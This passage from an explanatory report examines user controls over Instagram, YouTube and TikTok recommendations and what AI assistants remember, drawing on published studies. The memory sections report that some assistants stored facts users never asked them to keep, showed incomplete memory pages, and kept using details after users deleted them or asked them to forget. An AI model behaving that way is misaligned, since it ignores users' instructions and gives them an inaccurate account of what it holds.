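| Part removed, in order | Further loss in same-day delivery |
|---|---|
| Ranking bonus for added interests | 8.7 points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Filtering of topics people asked to see less of | No measurable change |
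| Dedicated search for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| **All of them** | **33.5 points** |

The order in which Meta removed the parts affects how much of the loss is attributed to each. Reserved positions are of little use without matching videos to fill them, so if Meta had removed the dedicated search first, the search would probably have looked more important and the reserved positions less so. The order doesn't affect the total loss, which comes from comparing the first group with the last.

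Instagram would have met many of these requests anyway. Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that about 46% of newly added interests would have got a matching video on the same day without this system. This is a rough estimate, since the experiment used a slightly narrower definition of delivery. People presumably often ask for things that Instagram already shows them, and anyone who watches enough videos will see a wide range of topics. Even so, raising the rate from about 46% to 80% is a large effect, much larger than researchers have achieved by editing text profiles of film viewers.

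But one video a day is a low standard. Guo and colleagues also report that for 82.6% of eligible users with at least one added interest, videos matching their added interests make up at least 5% of recommendations. These include videos that the ordinary recommender would have chosen anyway. Someone who adds "football" when a quarter of their feed is already football counts toward the 82.6% even if the edit changed nothing.

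These figures describe people who edited their lists, and the paper doesn't give the number who did. The writer at Social Media Today expected hardly anyone to bother, and had predicted the same when the feature reached Explore in April. The writer thinks such controls mostly reassure people. The designs that Mosseri showed in June would make editing easier, with a pull-down menu at the top of the feed and "more" and "less" buttons beneath each Reel. The small study of Compass, the YouTube browser extension, suggests that such prompts make a big difference to how often people edit.

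### When people ask for less

The case for obeying users is strongest when they ask to see less of a topic, but Guo and colleagues report much less about these requests than about requests for more. They give the percentage of requests to add a topic that the system met, but for requests to remove one, they give only the improvement from one extra step.

The standard way to show someone less of a topic is to filter it out. Instagram sorts videos into clusters of similar items, gathers candidates, and then drops those in clusters that match the unwanted topic. The filter can miss videos on the topic that are in other clusters. If Dana asks for less "road rage", a clip of two drivers shouting in a car park might get through because it is in a cluster of arguments or dashboard-camera footage.

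The extra step lowers the ranking of ordinary recommendations that resemble the unwanted topic, whatever cluster they are in. Meta randomly assigned some users to either the filter alone or the filter plus this step, then measured what share of the topics they had rejected still appeared in their recommendations. With the extra step, that share was 11.8% lower on the same day, 21.8% lower after a week, 15.3% lower after two weeks and 24.0% lower after four.

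These are relative reductions, so they are hard to interpret without the starting rate. If half of all rejected topics came back on the same day under the filter alone, adding the demotion would bring that down to 44%. If one in ten came back, it would bring that down to about 9%. Dana would probably consider the first a broken control and the second a decent one, and the published figures are consistent with both. They do show that some rejected topics came back under the filter alone, and that some still came back with the demotion.

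Showing Dana a clip on a topic she has banned can also do more harm than failing to show her one she wants. Instagram can try again tomorrow with a woodworking video it didn't show her today, but if it shows her a road-rage clip at midnight and she watches to the end, the main recommender learns from that, even though the topic can't return to her list. Her viewing history then counts in favor of road-rage clips despite her ban, and only the filter and any demotion counteract that.

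### More likes, less viewing time

Guo and colleagues also compared how people reacted to videos that matched their added interests with how the same group reacted to their other recommendations in Reels. A second comparison was with videos that people found through Instagram's search.

| Videos matching an added interest | Compared with other recommendations | Compared with search results |
|---|---|---|
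| Likes | 11.55% against 9.90% | 1.9 times the rate |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 points more | 8.4 points fewer |
| Viewing time per video | 10% less | 26% more |

On controls such as "Interested" and "Not interested", people also gave the matching videos 6.44 positive taps for each negative one, compared with 2.95 for other recommendations. So when people expressed an opinion, they reacted more favourably to what they had asked for, but they skipped it more often and watched it for less time.

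This resembles the result of the news article experiment. Perhaps people add topics they approve of and then find them a little dull. If so, most of the missing 10% of viewing time is time they would rather not have spent, and a company that judged Your Algorithm by viewing time would mistake this improvement for a problem.

A less flattering explanation is that Instagram's first choices may be worse, because it has little evidence about what someone wants within a topic they have just added. A beginner who asks for woodworking and gets a forty-minute lecture on chisels will skip it without having benefited. Matching videos might also be shorter on average. The likes could be misleading too, because someone who has just asked for a topic may tap "like" to get more of it.

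The comparison can't settle this, since it is between different videos, which Meta didn't assign at random. The five-group experiment could have come closer, because its groups differed only in how faithfully Instagram followed their edits. Meta could have asked people in each group whether their time was well spent, or checked how often they came back. The results in the paper cover only whether Instagram showed people the videos they asked for, not whether following their edits made them better off or how much it reduced engagement.

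### What the list leaves out

Guo and colleagues define two separate goals. A profile is legible if people can judge whether it fits their interests. Recommendations are steerable if edits persist and measurably change what people see. They describe the list as a ranked subset of a larger layer of interests, which is only one part of the recommender, and don't claim to have made the rest of the system visible.

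When they matched people's histories to the interests that the system had kept, 54.4% of the events corresponded to at least one interest. Nearly half of what people had watched, liked or shared matched no interest even in the larger layer, and people see only the top of that layer. Some of those events are surely noise, such as a video that played while the phone was on a table, but the main recommender can learn from them whether or not any phrase describes them.

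In an essay that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces, Mosseri explains why the list took so long to arrive. Nobody could read the vectors that ranking systems use, but language models can now name a cluster of posts in ordinary language. The names are useful translations, but the ranking models still run on the vectors. Dana's list therefore influences a conventional recommender without replacing it.

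Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, from June 2026, describes how Explore recommends posts. The system gathers up to 1,500 posts, many of them because they resemble what the person has already engaged with. A neural network compares features of the user with features of each post and keeps the best 100, which a larger network then ranks by how likely the person is to engage with them. Meta lists more than thirty of the predictions used, such as whether someone will watch over 95% of a video or skip it within three seconds. Almost all the inputs it lists for these predictions are records of what the user or other people did, and none is a topic the user typed in. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* gives a similar account of the main feed, where one of the predictions is how long a person will stay in Reels after opening one from the feed.

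Neither list is complete, and CLEAR evidently adds terms of its own. But Dana can't turn off the behavioural predictions by editing her topics. She can't see or lower the estimate of how likely she is to finish a road-rage clip, and she can't see how much weight her edits carry against it.

The content rules may leave another gap by hiding the inferences that people have most reason to contest. Meta labels each possible interest for sensitivity and applies the labels before showing anyone their list. This protects people whose partner picks up their phone, and it matters more now that Instagram invites users to share the list. But if someone has watched a lot of videos about debt and Meta treats "money problems" as too sensitive to display, they won't find that interest on their list, even though the main recommender can keep learning from the same videos.

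All the evidence on how CLEAR performs comes from Meta, whose engineers built the system, chose the measures and decided which results to publish. They published some unflattering ones, including the shorter viewing time and the reasons people gave for rejecting interests, but not the starting rate for rejected topics, which would matter most to Dana. An outsider could estimate that rate by setting up accounts, using them to watch a lot of one topic, asking for less of it and counting how often it still appears. Researchers have tested the older feedback buttons on YouTube and TikTok this way.

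## Tests of feedback buttons on YouTube and TikTok

A user who taps "not interested" on a road-rage clip can't tell whether the system has recorded a dislike of that clip, of the channel, or of angry drivers in general. Researchers who measured the effect of pressing the button got very different results, depending on how often the user pressed it and what the user watched afterwards.

### Mozilla's experiment with volunteers

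The largest test came from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Ricks and McCrosky (2022), in *Does This Button Work?*, analysed data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every YouTube video. The researchers randomly assigned what the button did. Depending on the group, pressing it sent YouTube a dislike, sent "not interested", sent "don't recommend channel", removed the video from the volunteer's watch history, or, in a control group, sent nothing. Since all these volunteers saw the same button, differences between the groups should reflect what YouTube did with each signal.

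Volunteers rejected 30,314 videos between December 2021 and June 2022. The researchers paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, 24 research assistants then judged about 44,000 of these pairs. If the two videos were too similar, the later one counted as a bad recommendation. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented, compared with the control group.

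| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The assistants mostly judged pairs that a model had selected to include many likely matches, so these figures are better for comparing buttons than for estimating how common bad recommendations are. The model's estimate of the bad recommendation rate across all pairs in the control group was about 2.3%. If the buttons worked equally well everywhere, 1,000 later recommendations would include about 23 bad ones with no signal, 20 after "not interested" and 13 after "don't recommend channel".

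YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button has the clearest label for what it should do. In Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, videos from the rejected video's channel made up 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and 0.1% among people who used this button. Some of those people may have still been recommended the channel because they returned to it through a search, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

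YouTube objected to the premise, with a spokesperson saying in a statement carried by 9to5Google that "our controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. The spokesperson also complained that Mozilla had ignored how YouTube's systems work. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to*, the company's position was that the tools apply only to the particular video or channel. If so, many of the recommendations Mozilla counted as failures were ones YouTube had never meant to prevent. Mozilla had conceded part of this, writing that one press perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic for good and that people's later viewing might justify bringing it back.

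But YouTube's reply also means that its viewers had no button for refusing a topic. Dana would have to reject road-rage clips one at a time as new ones kept appearing. It is hard to see what she would lose if YouTube stopped showing them to her altogether, though the worry about echo chambers is reasonable for political viewpoints.

Tubefilter (2022) also questioned the study because the volunteers chose to take part and because Firefox competes with Google's Chrome browser. People who install such an extension are probably more annoyed with YouTube than most, which limits how far the results apply to everyone else. Random assignment still makes the comparison between buttons fair.

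### Forty presses in a row

"Not interested" performed worst in Mozilla's study but best in another test, two months after Mozilla stopped collecting data. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used sock-puppet accounts, which researchers run to imitate users. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the political right or criticism of religion, for up to half an hour each. It then repeated a single action 40 times. For example, an account testing "not interested" pressed the button on the first homepage video about its topic, reloaded the page and looked for another.

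For the accounts that used "not interested", the topic fell from 28.5% of homepage recommendations to 3.5%, a drop of 88% averaged over the four topics. Deleting videos from the watch history reduced the topic by 77% and "don't recommend channel" reduced it by 49%, while accounts that only reloaded the page saw slightly more of it. Each single-topic figure is based on about 50 recommendations, so how the actions rank is less certain than the large drop for "not interested".

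The two studies probably got different results because their users behaved differently. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, and otherwise used YouTube as they liked. The sock puppets pressed the button up to 40 times on one topic and stopped watching videos about it. Their presses also had to outweigh a history of only 40 videos, compared with perhaps thousands for a real person. The results suggest that YouTube treats a press as a piece of evidence. One press changes little, but someone who keeps pressing and stops watching can nearly clear a topic from the homepage.

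But Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any action on the recommendations that YouTube shows beside a playing video. Mozilla also found the buttons less effective there. It suggested that YouTube gives feedback less weight because the current video is such a strong signal of what the person might watch next. So if a friend sends Dana a road-rage clip, she could see more of them beside it, even if she has carefully cleaned up her homepage.

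### What YouTube has changed since

YouTube still lists "not interested" as a signal, alongside watch history, searches and likes. But in 2026 it changed how people can object to a video and added a new way to ask for one.

On 25 June YouTube announced that it was removing the dislike button from Shorts. It said a dislike could mean anything from poor sound to "not my cup of tea", and that it would rely on "Not Interested" and "Don't recommend this channel" instead. People who choose "Not Interested" are now asked why, according to PPC Land's *YouTube Shorts removes dislike button adds heart icon and 2x speed*. That could make a press less ambiguous, if the listed reasons include the person's actual one. For ordinary videos, YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* lists "I've already watched the video" and "I don't like the video", and neither would let Dana report being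 tired of the whole subject.

The dislike button remains on longer videos. Rumours of its removal spread in the autumn, but Stinson (2026) reported in *Can't Find YouTube's Dislike Button?* that YouTube was only rearranging the buttons that creators see on their own videos.

The other change lets people type a request in their own words, such as "guided meditations under 10 minutes", and get a separate feed that matches it. It has been available since 27 May to Americans who use YouTube in English. They must keep their watch and search history switched on, according to PPC Land's *YouTube lets viewers build their own feed with a text prompt*. YouTube allows one such feed at a time and deletes the request after 30 days without use.

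The request doesn't edit the ordinary home feed, though videos that people watch in the custom feed join their history and may influence the home feed. If Dana built a woodworking feed and watched it every afternoon, her usual feed would still be one tap away at midnight, with any change coming from the woodworking videos she had watched rather than from her request.

### TikTok accounts with identical histories

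TikTok's main feed, the For You page, learns quickly from what people watch, even if they follow nobody. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied accounts to test how the feed responds when someone rejects a video. They recorded the messages the TikTok app sends to report what an account has watched, changed them to appear to come from a new account, and sent them to TikTok's servers. The new account then got recommendations as though it had watched the same videos. In a check using cooking videos, the original account and four copies were shown similar shares of cooking videos, well above the shares shown to fresh accounts.

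Copying solves a problem that affects any study of real people, since nobody can both press a button and not press it. Each run had three phases of 200 videos:

1. An account searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds.
2. The researchers made four copies of this account. Two skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".
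3. One account from each pair carried on as before, while the other went back to watching the topic.

Kaplan and colleagues did this five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. A ChatGPT model judged whether each video was on the topic from its description, hashtags and similar text, and agreed with human judges about 94–96% of the time.

The feed adapted quickly in the first phase. Cooking and sports betting each reached 44.5% of the 200 videos, and fitness reached 38%. In accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% and the other two topics 1.5% each. An account that showed an interest in betting therefore got 89 betting videos in 200, compared with 3 for an account that skipped everything.

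The effect sizes for refusals come from a smaller trial with cooking, which also included accounts that never stopped watching.

| What the account did | Cooking videos in the feed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% | |
| Skipped them | 16% | 47.5% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% | 84.4% |

After accounts pressed "Not Interested", the test detected no more cooking in their feed than in an unpersonalised one. In ten of the fifteen full runs (three for cooking, three for fitness and four for betting), the button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. The other five runs showed no significant difference. The accounts that used the button had watched each video before rejecting it, so TikTok evidently gave the rejection more weight than the viewing.

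These accounts behaved more consistently than any person would. Over the course of 200 videos, they marked every matching video they recognised, using a button that TikTok puts in the Share menu or behind a long press. They never liked, shared or followed anything, and had no other interest that could take over the feed. The lack of other interests may make the experiment understate what people can achieve, since someone who starts watching woodworking gives TikTok something to show instead of betting. Kaplan and colleagues also point out that a statistically significant reduction can still disappoint users. At 4.75%, about ten of every 200 videos would still be about cooking.

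### When a refused topic comes back

In the third phase, Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the account that resumed watching a topic received significantly more of it than the account that kept refusing it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
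| **All topics** | **11 of 15** | **5 of 15** |

With five runs per topic, the differences between topics could be chance. The total for "Not Interested" may be lower because the button had left few betting clips for the account to go back to watching, which is a simpler explanation than TikTok still taking the refusal into account. Kaplan and colleagues kept the phases to 200 videos partly because more refusals might have left no such clips. The button may therefore delay a topic's return by making the first clip rarer, without making TikTok less likely to show more once the person has watched it.

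"Relapse" implies that TikTok made a mistake, but the experiment can't establish that, because the accounts had no wishes to respect or ignore. Suppose two people leave the same record. Priya marks cooking videos "Not Interested" while she is ill and put off by food. Six weeks later she watches a recipe to the end, and she is glad when more appear. Tom marks betting videos "Not Interested" because he is trying to stop gambling. Six weeks later, on a bad night, he watches one to the end. If TikTok brings the topic back for both of them, Priya gets videos she wants again, while Tom gets videos he still wants to avoid.

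The two logs differ only in topic, which is only a hint about whether people want to watch these videos. Some people are trying to stop watching food videos, and some follow betting for their work.

Searching for recipes is more informative than watching a clip that the feed has already started, because searching takes a decision. A platform could therefore require a search before it lifts a user's refusal of a topic. It could also ask: "You wanted to see less betting. Should we bring it back?" Tom's answer would probably depend on whether the platform asked that night or the next morning. Asking about every topic would tire people, and choice fatigue is already an issue in European law.

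Or the platform could keep a refusal until the person withdraws it, as Instagram does with edits to its list of topics. Priya would then miss some recipes until she remembered to change the setting, but without that rule Tom could lose money. Losing money is worse than missing recipes, which is a good reason to let refusals stand by default, as long as people can find and undo them easily. On YouTube, people have to go to "Other activity" on a separate Google page to clear their "not interested" feedback (YouTube).

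Mozilla's volunteers described rejected topics returning in ordinary use. "Eventually it always comes back," one said. In December 2021, another removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of videos with similar titles, including "A Dad Drank A Snowglobe", and eventually the cookie-dough video itself. Mozilla doesn't say whether this person watched any of them, so it's unclear whether YouTube ignored a refusal or followed a new interest. Removing a video from the history may also be a poor way to refuse it, since it deletes the record that the person has seen it.

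### How many people know about these controls

A control can only help people who know about it. In 2018, the Pew Research Center directed a representative sample of 963 American Facebook users to a page listing the interests Facebook had inferred about them for advertisers. *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin and Rainie, 2019) reported that 74% hadn't known the list existed. Some 59% said it described them accurately, 27% said it didn't, and 51% were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it.

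Inaccuracy explains only part of that discomfort. Among people who thought their list was wrong, 78% were uncomfortable with it, but so were 48% of those who thought it was right. Correcting errors would not help this second group, who might have wanted Facebook to delete the list or not make one at all.

Liu and colleagues provide newer figures from a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, weighted to match the population by age and gender. They asked respondents about using the button only if they knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, and about its effectiveness only if they had used it to deal with those recommendations.

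| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted recommendations | Effectiveness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 56% | 83% | 3.4 |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 |
| Don't recommend channel | 35% | 81% | 4.1 |

People knew most about the button they found least useful. Most of those who knew about "not interested" had used it, which suggests that more people skip it because they don't know about it than because they don't care to use it. People rated the channel button most useful and deletion second, the same order as in Mozilla's experiment, but "not interested" worked best for the sock puppets. This difference would make sense if few people press the button forty times in a row, as the sock puppets did.

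Someone who has used a button once may use it often or rarely. Mozilla's volunteers who had only YouTube's own controls gave about 37 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, and those who also had the one-click "Stop Recommending" button gave 80. A few very active people made these averages unreliable, but when Mozilla left out anyone with more than 50 pieces of feedback, the rates were 23 and 50, a statistically significant difference. The extra button didn't reduce how much people watched.

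Even so, if the groups were of equal size, only about a third of the volunteers who had the button ever pressed it, and they had installed an extension built for that purpose. The general public would probably press it less. YouTube's redesign of Shorts makes objecting harder, because it removes the only negative button on the screen and leaves the more precise ones in the three-dot menu.

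## What AI assistants remember about their users

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep information about their users and reuse it in later conversations. A user who objects to something an assistant has remembered can type "forget that", without having to find the right button as a YouTube viewer who objects to a video must. Most of this memory is ordinary sentences, so it should be easier to read and correct than a recommender's vectors. But when researchers tested five assistants in the summer of 2026, the pages that show users what an assistant remembers left out more than half of what the researchers could find. Some assistants also kept answering questions about users who had deleted everything.

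### Where the information sits

Suppose Dana comes home furious and types, "A van driver cut me up and I followed him for a mile, shouting. Help me write to his company." After drafting the letter, the assistant can keep information about her for later use in several ways.

An AI assistant can save an entry about a user, a short note such as "Dana gets into arguments with other drivers". The system stores the note separately from the conversation and can add it to the text the language model reads in later conversations. ChatGPT's memory began this way in April 2024, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*.

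An assistant can also search old conversations for relevant passages, or a background process can condense them into a summary. ChatGPT has had such a background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, since April 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a version that no longer needs the saved entries. The process can update the summary as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a past trip once July is over. It can also combine many conversations into a conclusion the person never stated. After a few more late-night letters, Dana's summary might describe her as often angry about driving.

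The language model also estimates traits of the user while it processes a conversation. It turns the text into long lists of numbers, which can encode an estimate that the writer is, say, a man in his thirties, even if no note or summary mentions age or sex. The numbers are temporary, but the model computes new ones from what Dana types next.

Editing a saved entry gives users more direct control than editing a label on Instagram's list of topics, because the language model reads the entry and uses its words to write an answer. However, the model may also be able to read the conversation the entry came from, which would weaken that control.

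### What ChatGPT saved, and who asked for it

OpenAI writes that saved entries depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, checked this against the records of 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had obtained their data through their legal right of access and then donated it. ChatGPT had made 2,050 memory entries for 65 of them. The researchers searched the message just before each entry for phrases such as "remember", "note that" or "add to memory", and found one in only 84 cases (4%).

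A keyword search will miss some requests. The paper lists only English phrases, and most of its participants lived in Europe. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, got almost the same result from a larger and very different group. They searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found none behind 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

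People don't necessarily object when an assistant remembers something they didn't ask it to. Someone who mentions being vegetarian while asking for a recipe is probably glad not to have to repeat it. But these entries are an odd sort of stated preference. People said most of these things to get help with one task, as Dana did when describing the chase for the letter, and not to tell the assistant how to treat them from then on.

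Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said and about 330 were not, so invention seems to be a fairly small problem. The content was often intimate. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label each entry, and 52% were labelled as containing psychological content, such as the user's emotions, beliefs or intentions. One entry records a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. A recommender might act on something similar, but no behavioural log contains a sentence like that.

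GPT-4o also labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. These shares are rough, because the model agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average in a sample of 100 entries. OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. If the 7% is about right, some 140 entries were sensitive. Even if all 84 requests had concerned sensitive matters, ChatGPT would have saved nearly 60 sensitive entries without being asked.

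Zaman and Hoque's larger study looked specifically at health, but its main figure is hard to rely on. They classify 41% of memory entries as health disclosures, yet they give 82% of entries the lowest risk score, which their scale reserves for text without personal health data. Many of the supposed disclosures were just a person's age, sex or occupation. More usefully, they observe that an entry can turn a passing complaint into a lasting trait. For example, someone asks about a cough, and the system records that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Instagram users rejected many interests because the interests had been temporary, and an undated entry can become outdated in the same way.

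Both studies may be difficult to repeat. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026, ChatGPT showed people a summary by default instead of a list of entries, and that, as far as they could tell, users' exported data no longer included the entries. The newer memory may well be more accurate, but outsiders now have less data to check it against.

### What people can see and change

All three of the best-known assistants now let people read and edit some of their memory. The table compares the main controls.

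| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can read | A summary, or a list of entries in the older version | A list of topics, each with its text | A summary, since November 2026 |
| How they correct it | Type a correction or highlight the text | Edit the topic or tell Claude in a chat | Edit the summary |
| What can remain after they delete a chat | Saved entries made from it | Memories made from it | The same facts in connected apps |

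OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. Below some answers, ChatGPT also lists the chats, files or emails that contributed to them, though this list may be incomplete too.

People can tell ChatGPT "Don't mention this again". It will then refer to the subject less often, but the source stays in place. To remove a fact, they have to remember everywhere they mentioned it. They have to delete the saved entry and the chat where they first mentioned the fact, then look for it in the summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

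Claude's current memory dates from August 2026. It saves topics while people chat, and Anthropic promises in *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* that everything it remembers appears in the list and that a correction applies to every later conversation. This is the clearest commitment to obeying edits from any of the three companies. But paying users can also have Claude search their old chats, so a fact they deleted from memory may still turn up. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the topics Claude made from it, whereas in the previous version it also removed the chat from the memory summary.

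By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. Users can turn this on, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy that matters for meal planning. Claude doesn't save some information, including immigration status and criminal history, even if the user asks it to. The notice is a good idea because people see it while they can still remember what they said and why. ChatGPT also has a notification for saved entries, but it didn't always appear when Zaman and Hoque tried it themselves.

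Gemini had the weakest controls for most of 2026. People could type in facts for it to remember, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains, but to remove something Gemini had learned from a connected app, they had to delete every chat containing it and disconnect the app. Google warned in March that doing only one of these was not enough. Removing a single fact learned from Gmail therefore meant that Gemini could no longer use any of the user's email. The memory summary released on 10 November lets people see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers. It is officially limited to adults in the United States with a paid plan, although Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that it also worked on a free account outside the country.

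People will look for these pages only if they know that memory lasts. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, nearly all of them students or graduates in their twenties. Some believed that an assistant remembers things only within one chat, so they would open a new one for a fresh start. Others thought their conversations became part of the model's training data, where nobody could remove them. Either belief gives people a reason not to look for a delete button. Once the interviewers explained what memory could involve, participants wanted to approve entries before the system saved them and to control what it inferred.

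### How much the memory page left out

A company's help page can explain what a control is for, but not how well it works. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Replika, a companion chatbot, in June and July 2026. They invented two people, gave each 83 personal details, and had them mention these details in ordinary conversations without asking the assistant to remember anything. The details had unusual values, so a correct answer was unlikely to be a lucky guess.

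The researchers then deleted the conversations but left the memory in place. They looked at the memory page if there was one, asked what the assistant remembered about the user, and finally asked about each detail separately. The table converts their percentages into counts out of 83 details.

| Assistant | On the memory page | In answer to a general question | In answer to specific questions | Found by any of these |
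|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| **Average** | **17** | **19** | **35** | **41** |

On average, specific questions revealed 21.2 percentage points more of the 83 details than the memory page did. The abstract's "around 20%" refers to this gap, not the share of stored details that people can see. That share was about two-fifths, since the pages showed 17 details on average and the researchers found 41.

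ChatGPT kept the most details and left the most off its page, 34 in all. Claude came closest to showing everything. Its page listed 21 of the 26 details found, and its answers also gave 21, including the five missing from the page. Copilot and Gemini showed nothing, so their users had no list to correct.

Asking an assistant what it remembers, as OpenAI suggests, is a poor substitute for a complete list. Claude mentioned five details when the researchers asked a general question and 21 when they asked about each detail. Dana would have to guess what the assistant might remember about her and then ask about each guess.

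The products have changed since the test. Anthropic replaced Claude's memory in August, Gemini now has a summary, and OpenAI was still extending its new memory to free accounts, the kind the researchers used. The test also involved only two invented people. It shows that a memory page can be badly incomplete, but the ranking of the five assistants may no longer hold.

### What was left after deletion

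Jarin and colleagues next deleted everything they could, including the conversations and the memory, waited 48 hours and repeated their questions. The table gives the share of specific questions that drew out the correct detail. These shares are lower than the previous table implies because the researchers asked each question several times and, for that table, counted a detail as stored if it appeared even once.

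| Assistant | Conversations deleted, memory kept | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

Deletion worked almost completely for Claude and completely for Gemini in this version of the test. (The paper's statement that all five assistants retained something also relies on harder tests.) Deletion made hardly any difference for Copilot. ChatGPT still answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly, including some about a bowel disease, drug use and a break with the person's parents.

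Delay is one possible explanation, since OpenAI says that deletions take time to spread through its systems. It allows itself up to 30 days to delete what it has derived from past chats when someone turns off the feature that uses them. A test after two days could have run before the deletion finished, and repeating the questions after five weeks would show whether the details eventually disappear. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted entries for up to 30 days, but it describes these as being for safety and debugging, which wouldn't explain why ChatGPT used the details in its answers. Even if the details do disappear within weeks, that is too late for someone who deletes a diagnosis before handing a shared tablet to a relative that evening.

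The result also makes the earlier table harder to interpret, because the researchers deleted the conversations before comparing the memory page with the assistants' answers. If ChatGPT could still draw on deleted conversations, some of the details missing from its page may have come from those conversations rather than from a hidden part of its memory. The two cases are much the same for the user, since in both ChatGPT can use information that its settings don't show. But a company would fix a hidden memory by showing more of it, and leftover conversations by deleting them properly.

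### Why a deleted fact can come back

Deleting a prompt may not be enough either, because other messages can reveal the same fact. In an example from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026), a user mentions living in Paris, then later deletes that message and the assistant's acknowledgement of it. But two of the assistant's later replies took the location into account, so anyone who reads them, including the language model, can infer where the user lives.

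Ohrimenko found versions of this problem in several products. ChatGPT repeated a fact that a user had just asked it to forget. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories but mentioned it again because the fact was still in the chat history. Gemini let people delete individual messages, but its replies still contained the deleted information.

Limiting how far back the model can see doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it sees only the five most recent messages. When it writes the eighth message, it can no longer see the first, which was about Paris. But it could see the first message when it wrote the fourth, so the fourth, which is still in view, can still reveal the location.

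Ohrimenko's definition of deletion therefore covers everything that a message might have influenced. If m is the message and m′ stands for any reply that the model wrote with m in view, the set to delete is

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every such m′

The definition applies to each m′ in turn, so it also covers replies that the information reached indirectly. It is strict, since a reply about pasta counts if Paris was in the model's context when the model wrote it. In a system that always shows the model the whole conversation, deleting the opening message would require deleting every later reply. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, reduces the number of replies that must be deleted by showing the model only the earlier messages relevant to each question and recording which ones it used. In her experiments, this removed most of the targeted information, and the assistant could still answer questions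 about the rest.

The method follows information from a message to the replies based on it, but Dana would need to work backward from an inferred preference to the messages it came from. If she deletes "often angry about driving" from her summary, she leaves the evidence for it, which might include the letter to the van company, a question about dashboard cameras and a request for the rules on tailgating. None of these came from the deleted description, so a record of dependencies wouldn't mark them for deletion, and the description could reappear in the next summary.

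She could delete all those chats, but she may want to keep the letter. If she doesn't delete them all, the system has to remember her objection, as Instagram does. A note such as "do not describe Dana as angry about driving" is nearly as revealing as the description she removed. OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of an instruction ChatGPT should follow, and an assistant can't obey that without some record of Stan.

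People who delete something from an assistant's memory may therefore want one of two conflicting things. Some worry about who else might read the information and want no trace of it. Others are tired of advice based on an old diet or a former partner and want the assistant to stop using the information, which a lasting note achieves better than deleting it. A delete button that doesn't let people choose between these will fail some of them. ChatGPT offers both options, but "Don't mention this again" promises only fewer references, and an assistant can leave out Stan's name while still choosing restaurants to avoid him.

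### Guesses inside the network

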